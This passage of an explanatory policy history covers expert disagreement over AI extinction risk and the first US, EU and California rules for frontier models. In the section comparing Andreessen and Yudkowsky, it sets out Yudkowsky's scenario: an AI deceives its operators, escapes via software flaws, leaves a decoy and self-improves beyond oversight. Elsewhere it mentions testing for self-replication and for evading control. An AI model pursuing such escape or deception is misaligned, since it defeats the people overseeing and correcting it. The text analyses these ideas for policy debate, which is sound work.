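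Field also gave participants a short text to read. Some got a warning about AI by a well-known researcher or commentator, and others got a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether education would persuade people, but the adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one, and its sceptics did not change their views after 80 hours on the subject. Unfamiliarity may explain some people's views, but it cannot explain the views of these sceptics.

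The survey also found some agreement between the two sides. About 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

### Breaking arguments into premises

Surveys can only offer answers that their designers thought of. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, worked instead from what people had said in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many prominent people in AI. They treated each opinion as a conclusion supported by five possible types of premise:

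- a claim about how things are or have been;
- a forecast;
- a claim about what causes what;
- a definition;
- a judgement about what is good or bad.

Two AI models independently extracted the premises from summaries of the interviews, and another model compared and combined the results. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. Truong and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and had the models look for the "root" of each disagreement, the earliest conflict that did not depend on another.

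Among 1,072 pairs in which the speakers disagreed, the root of the disagreement was a causal claim in 37%, a forecast in 27%, a claim of fact in 19%, a definition in 17% and a value judgement in only 1%. Many of the causal disputes were about whether engineers can design AI to behave well or whether its behaviour emerges from training in ways nobody can foresee.

In this scheme, a "fact" is anything a speaker asserts without giving a cause, whether or not anyone could check it. For example, LeCun says that engineers can control AI through its design, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models class this dispute as factual, even though no existing experiment could settle it.

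### Andreessen and Yudkowsky compared

A September 2026 revision of the paper compares Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen concludes that the extinction argument is unfounded speculation, while Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals could deceive its operators and escape their control.

Yudkowsky notes that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. He argues that an AI that understood its situation could escape by finding flaws in the software or manipulating people. It would prefer this to asking someone to copy it, since asking is slow and might alert people. In his scenario, the AI would leave a decoy behind, then improve itself on less closely watched computers until it could kill everyone.

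The models found four conflicts with Andreessen's argument:

| Subject | Andreessen | Yudkowsky | Position in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Warnings of extinction contain nothing testable | A specific, testable event marks the critical moment | Root |
| Coherence | The warnings contradict themselves | There is a coherent route by which AI could escape | Root |
| The future | Destruction of humanity is highly improbable | An escaped AI could improve itself and kill everyone | Follows from coherence |
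| What counts as science | A claim without a testable hypothesis is speculation | A detailed account of the mechanism is a real prediction | Follows from testability |

Truong and colleagues conclude that Yudkowsky and Andreessen partly disagree about what kind of claim can count as evidence. This fits Andreessen's essays, where he made the same complaint about testable hypotheses. It also shows why more experiments might not resolve the disagreement. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws or conceals its actions, but nobody can safely test whether it would go on to kill everyone. Yudkowsky would treat a model's success at the first two as a warning about the third, which Andreessen could still call speculation.

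However, the comparison leaves out an important part of their disagreement, which is whether AI would have the wrong goals. The models compared one argument from each man, and neither argument included a premise about this. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about what an AI with the wrong goals could do. Andreessen could accept all of it and still deny that AI would have such goals, as in his claim that AI is code that people own and control.

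The method has broader limitations. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and about 88% of the speakers were men. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 arguments, 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic, so one unusual speaker can affect dozens of pairs. Agreement between AI models does not prove that their interpretations are correct, since they may share the same errors. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work, by a team that included Koçak and Puranam, in which such models attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. The same error in this study would favor its main result.

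The finding that values hardly matter is especially doubtful. Speakers left more than 90% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to supply them. The premises they added for Yampolskiy included that the destruction of humanity is bad, which nobody in the debate denies. People can agree on that and still disagree about how many present lives to risk for future ones, or how much power to give a regulator. These disagreements are central to arguments about policy, but an analysis of arguments about extinction can easily leave them out.

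Some of the comparisons on other subjects did reveal a conflict of values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared, and also about whether a change that benefits people on average needs an emergency response if it harms many of them.

### Forecasts and outcomes up to 2026

By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament had answers. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on these, and both had underestimated AI progress. This counts against the assumption that AI will change slowly, but it gives no reason to trust the specialists more, because they made the same mistake.

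The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

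The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases where AGI arrives, so the date by which experts give AGI an overall 50% chance is later. An overall chance of 50% requires a 62.5% chance within those cases (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Experts put 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the overall 50% date lies somewhere between the two. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is different from what will be true. That distinction has caused trouble before. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute corrected its report after a reader found an error in how it treated a similar question.

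The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts would be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

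Forecasters had already begun to revise their views. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

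*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which is known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. People who care a great deal about AI risk can therefore revise their timelines in either direction in response to evidence, even if that evidence does not change their minds about the danger.

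### What evidence can settle

Researchers can use measurements to answer questions about the present, such as whether companies are already replacing workers with AI or whether a model can find security flaws. Forecasts about AI's abilities will prove right or wrong with time. Truong and colleagues think that experiments and simulations could also address disputes about the effects of regulation and whether society could manage a catastrophe.

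Evidence about control is less conclusive. Researchers can test whether a safeguard works on today's models, and repeated failures would be a strong reason to doubt it. Success would be weaker evidence, because a more capable model might defeat the same safeguard. Any conclusion about superintelligence from these tests depends on how far the results are assumed to carry over. The sceptical and concerned forecasters started with different assumptions about this.

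Even the arrival of 2100 would settle less than it might seem. Suppose that someone today gives equal credence to the two groups' final forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, and that no existential catastrophe happens. The concerned group gave that outcome an 80% chance, and the sceptics gave it 99.88%. The person's confidence in the sceptics' forecast should then rise from 50% to

0.9988 ÷ (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%.

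Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against a forecast of a 20% chance of extinction, but very strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain extinction. Extinction would refute the sceptics, but too late to be useful.

Legislators have to decide politically who should bear the burden of proof and how to weigh a small chance of extinction against delays to new medicines. Experiments can't settle these questions, and better forecasts would only make the options clearer.

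Tests of dangerous abilities are among the few kinds of evidence that both groups of forecasters said would change their minds, if only a little. But people can accept a test result and still disagree about what it means. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports such a disagreement over measurements of AI's ability to do AI research, where some expect enormous economic effects and others doubt them. It would help if both sides stated before a test what they would conclude from each result, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration did. Legislators could similarly write into a law which test results would bring stricter rules into force and which would let them lapse.

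## The first national and European rules, 2023 and 2024

The demands of spring 2023 reached legislators within weeks. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels had to decide whether to regulate only the uses of AI, as the European Union had planned, or the most powerful models as well. By the end of 2024, both the United States and the European Union had rules for such models and used a compute threshold to decide which ones to cover.

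### Altman's proposal for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms, and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Altman's answer:

- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet.
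- Independent experts would audit whether a model met the safety standards.

Altman proposed a preemptive restriction that would cover his own company. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was more cautious because it suggested "licensing or registration requirements". Registration alone would let a government see what companies are doing but not stop them.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the models of 2023 did not need them. Under his proposal, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence. This fits the ethics camp's complaint about executives who prefer rules on future systems. But Altman also supported some rules for existing products, including labels on generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training.

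The other witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Gary Marcus wanted a review like the one for new medicines, in which a developer must show before wide release that the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, with no regulation of the technology itself. Hirono saw a problem with this, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud.

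Jason Matheny, head of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, asked for licences in April, before Altman did, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licences for "highly capable models" in July. Claims Journal (2023) reported that some smaller competitors feared such rules would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

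Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, proposed a licensing body that September, but Congress never created one. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Company promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. As the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out, they would:

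1. have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with weapons, self-replication and bias;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
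7. research risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Some of the newcomers were not building frontier models, so the White House changed the scope for those companies to models more powerful than their own best.

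Legislators can treat voluntary promises as a substitute for law, which supports regulatory restraint, or as a first draft of law, which supports acting now. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House described the AI companies' promises as an "important bridge to government action". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Paul Scharre, a policy researcher quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

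*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that category.

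A company could score low and still have kept its promises. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. But the administration had set up no way to monitor the promises, so the public could not tell whether a company that disclosed little had kept them, or whether the companies would have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and a public progress report after six months.

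### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its main safety rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

The rule applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more exact definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

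A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The order did not let officials block a release, however bad the results were. Until the government published guidance on testing, companies only had to report results from tests they had chosen to run. This reporting duty was much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed in May.

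Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training a model up to the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. Actual training would take longer because clusters run below their theoretical maximum. The requirement meant officials could find out about these clusters before anyone used them to train a model that large.

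The rest of the order covered many issues besides frontier models. The table sorts the main provisions by who had asked for similar measures, though several had support from more than one group.

| Subject | What the order required | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models and clusters | Reports to the government | Safety camp |
| Cloud computing | A proposed rule making American providers report foreign customers who train large models | Safety camp, including the Future of Life Institute in *Policymaking in the Pause* |
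| Synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen orders | Safety camp |
| Discrimination | Guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on tenant screening; coordinated enforcement of civil rights law | Ethics camp |
| Workers | Studies of job losses; principles for employers; guidance that they must pay monitored staff for all hours worked | Ethics camp and trade unions |
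| AI-generated content | A report on labelling and detection, then guidance | Safety and ethics camps |
| Open weights | A public consultation and a report, but no restrictions | People on both sides of the dispute |
| Research and skills | Shared computing power for researchers; easier visas for AI specialists | Supporters of faster development |

The safety camp got the new duty on AI companies, while the ethics camp mostly got instructions to federal agencies to write guidance and make better use of laws they already enforced. This was partly because the United States already had laws against discrimination but none on training frontier models.

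It also fell short of what civil rights groups had asked for. Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) reported that more than 60 organisations had written to Biden in September about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. In the letter, published by the Center for American Progress (2023), they asked for the principles to bind all federal agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exception for police or national security. They warned that merely including the principles in guidance on the government's own use of AI would not be enough.

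Biden's order nevertheless left the government's use of AI mostly to such guidance. It required a report on the use of AI in areas such as sentencing, police surveillance and crime prediction, with recommended limits. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups behind the letter, welcomed the order but called for more action on harmful uses of AI by police.

The safety camp also had good access to the people drafting the order. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had appeared in the capital within months. RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on topics including the risks of advanced AI. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the safety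 section. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, cited this reporting in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), testimony that a RAND official gave to the Senate six weeks before Biden signed the order. That is fairly strong evidence of RAND's influence. But Cruz was wrong to say that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the general reporting threshold, so most developers had nothing to report.

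Cruz also quoted a RAND paper from April 2024, which warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider legislation. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They agreed to cooperate on identifying the risks and on policies to address them, but set no binding rules. China's signature showed that a shared statement was possible, contrary to the more pessimistic versions of the China argument.

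The summit's focus on frontier models pleased the safety camp. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that the British government had left out the people most affected by AI. Vice President Kamala Harris, who attended, argued for a broader definition of AI safety that included threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity.

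Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The institutes would employ government researchers to test frontier models, so that officials would not have to rely on companies' own results. Leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test models before release. Governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

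Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or delay its release. Access depended on agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. Government evaluation therefore began as another voluntary arrangement, though with independent testers.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is a conditional form of preemptive restriction, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

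### The EU AI Act meets ChatGPT

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, first proposed an AI Act in April 2021. It had four levels of risk based on what a system was for, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as software for choosing job applicants. A chatbot would mostly just have to disclose that it was a machine, and a spam filter would face no new duties.

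Montgomery praised this approach in the Senate, but it fits general-purpose models like GPT-4 badly because they have no single intended use. If the law covers only the finished product, a small company that builds a hiring tool on such a model is responsible for flaws it cannot inspect or fix. If the law treats the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, its developer faces strict rules even if most people use it to write emails.

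OpenAI lobbied against treating its models as high-risk. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published the following June, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate to require licences for AI models, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. His positions were compatible, because the licences he proposed were for future models, but they also suited OpenAI's business.

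The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, with a new set of duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data for many uses. Developers would have to:

- assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- check the quality of their training data and look for bias;
- register their models in an EU database;
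- for generative models, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training.

The duties applied to models of every size. But Parliament did not class the models as high-risk in themselves, which was the outcome OpenAI most wanted. Lobbying was not necessarily the reason, because the argument about intended uses also had merit.

### The compromise of December 2023

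Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on the final text. By October their negotiators were working on a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and in November they circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

Under the three governments' plan, developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. The plan was close to regulatory restraint on timing, since it set no penalties at first but let the EU introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes of conduct. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI and that untested rules for models would hold back European companies.

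The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with OpenAI, had lobbied for a lighter approach. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral. The companies' concern about American dominance was reasonable, but it did not require exempting every foundation model, since a high threshold could spare smaller developers. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which made its appeal to European independence less persuasive.

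Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept the tiers and renamed the models "general-purpose AI models".

| Type of model | Developer's duties |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation for regulators; give information to companies that build on the model; have a policy for complying with copyright law; publish a summary of the training data |
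| Open-source models without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
| Models with systemic risk | All four general duties, plus evaluation and adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

"Systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. It can fine a developer for breaches, up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

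The compromise gave most camps part of what they wanted. The safety camp got compulsory testing and incident reports. The ethics camp got public summaries of training data, although details of a model's design and energy use go only to regulators. Defenders of open weights got a partial exemption. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, but they kept a role for codes. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but a company that ignores the code has the same legal duties and faces the same fines.

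The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The EU later postponed some other parts of the law. Developers do not need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, but the Act requires them to reduce the risks they find, which Biden's order did not.

### How a compute threshold works

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

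operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are mostly the network's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the network performs two operations with each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

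6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training Meta's model took nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only 38% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Meta could have kept a model of this size below the European threshold by training it on no more than about 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass the American one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (US order)? |
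|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion used per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented larger run | 405 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The main criticism of these thresholds is that they can miss a more capable model trained with less compute. One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. A regulator looking only at training compute would have examined Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3.

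The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. As algorithms improve, developers can build capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of them. The threshold also covers models that are no longer unusual as companies spend more on training. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations by mid-2025.

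Another weakness of counting training operations became obvious in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working on a problem for longer. Users can make such a model more capable after training by paying for more computing, which the count does not include.

Altman had told the Senate that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. A capability threshold is closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can only test for it once the model exists, and if a dangerous result brings stricter rules, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly. With a compute threshold, the developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and regulators can check the figure against the developer's chips and electricity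 use.

In 2024, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The EU uses its threshold in roughly this way, since the Commission can add a model below it, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the developer of a model above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The American order set a lower threshold for biological models because even a small model may be dangerous in that field. The order also required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the Commission can amend the European threshold without a new law.

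The threshold works fairly well as a filter, because a mistake usually means an unnecessary report or a model that officials must find some other way. It would work much less well as the basis for a ban. A cap at 10²⁵ operations would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B but allowed DeepSeek-V3.

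## California's safety bill and the state laws that followed, 2024 and 2025

Biden's order let officials see test results but gave them no power to act on them, and the next president could cancel it. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to put stronger duties into California law. It was the first American test of the safety camp's programme as binding law. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

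### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Another company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the bill's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

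The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included certain cyberattacks, and crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition applied a simple test of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

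A developer had to:

- write a safety plan before training, publish it with limited redactions, and follow it;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled;
- test the model for critical harm before using or releasing it, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests;
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
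- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also protected employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers who warned the state about a critical risk, even if their company had broken no law.

Several of these duties resemble the Future of Life Institute's demands of April 2023, but the institute wanted strict liability, while the bill mostly required only "reasonable care". The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney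 general could also seek damages and court orders.

Most of these measures called for immediate action. The duty to withhold a dangerous model was a preemptive restriction, but the developer first judged whether the model was dangerous, and no official had to approve a release.

### How amendments changed it

The original bill was closer to self-licensing. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that it neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. Later versions dropped this test, and legislators added the $100 million floor in June.

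Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for the results of poor safety practices and to leave the details of those practices to them. In August, Wiener accepted many of its requests:

- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, only take reasonable care.
- A planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared. A nine-member board remained, mainly to approve updated thresholds and other regulations.
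- The state could no longer seek civil penalties before any harm or imminent threat, though it could still ask a court to stop a violation.
- Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. The concessions in the bill did not win over the other large developers.

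### Supporters and opponents

Hinton and Bengio backed the bill and called it a bare minimum for effective regulation. Musk said it was a tough call but California should probably pass it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Altman had asked the US Senate for stricter rules than the bill's a year earlier, so OpenAI's position was consistent only if it expected Congress to act. Meta objected to the burden on open models, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the burden on start-ups.

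Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for work on image recognition, argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and deprive universities of open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, but a university researcher with no commercial ties could have made the same argument.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). They asked Newsom for a veto, partly because they thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms such as disinformation and discrimination. This was the ethics camp's complaint, now used to support a veto that the largest companies wanted. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill separately.

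### Prison for developers and the end of open weights

The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, but no version of the bill made that a crime. Until August, a developer who knowingly lied in a certificate to the state could have faced a perjury charge. The final text had no criminal penalties.

The claim that the bill would end open weights had a stronger basis. Critics feared that a developer who published a model could not switch off every copy. But the shutdown duty in the final text applied only to models that the developer directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted. The bill also did not cover the open models of the time, since even Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold.

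The bill would have required the developer of a future open model above the threshold to test how others might modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and would have barred the developer from publishing it if the risk was unreasonable. That standard would have been harder to meet with open weights, because the developer loses control of the copies. The bill could therefore have stopped some open releases without banning open weights.

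The bill's wording on modified copies was also muddled. Taken literally, the definition of a "derivative" included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although people can remove safeguards for far less. This was probably a drafting error, but it would have left room for legal disputes.

### The rival polls

Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024 and found that 59%, 65% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in support and 46% against.

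The institute asked people about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take proper precautions and their model caused a catastrophe. The Chamber told people that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California.

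The institute's description was closer to the text, but it left out the costs. The Chamber's was misleading about start-ups, since the bill imposed developer duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. Changing the wording could more than halve support, which suggests that few people had a firm opinion of the bill. The polls are fair evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but poor evidence of support for this particular law.

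### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but rejected two of its opponents' main arguments. He denied that there was "no problem here to solve", and he said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's first complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a real weakness. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost could change only with inflation. DeepSeek-V3, released three months after the veto at a reported training cost of under $6 million, would have been exempt whatever compute threshold the agency set. But this is an argument for covering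 more models, which makes it an odd reason to veto the bill.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The European Commission's original approach was to regulate AI by how it is used. This works badly for weapons, because a person can ask a chatbot about pathogens from home, which no regulator would call a high-risk setting.

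Newsom's third reason was that rules should rest on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The evidence was thin in 2024, particularly on biological weapons. Yet in the same message he said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, which is the hard part of the evidence dilemma. The bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring companies to run tests and keep the results.

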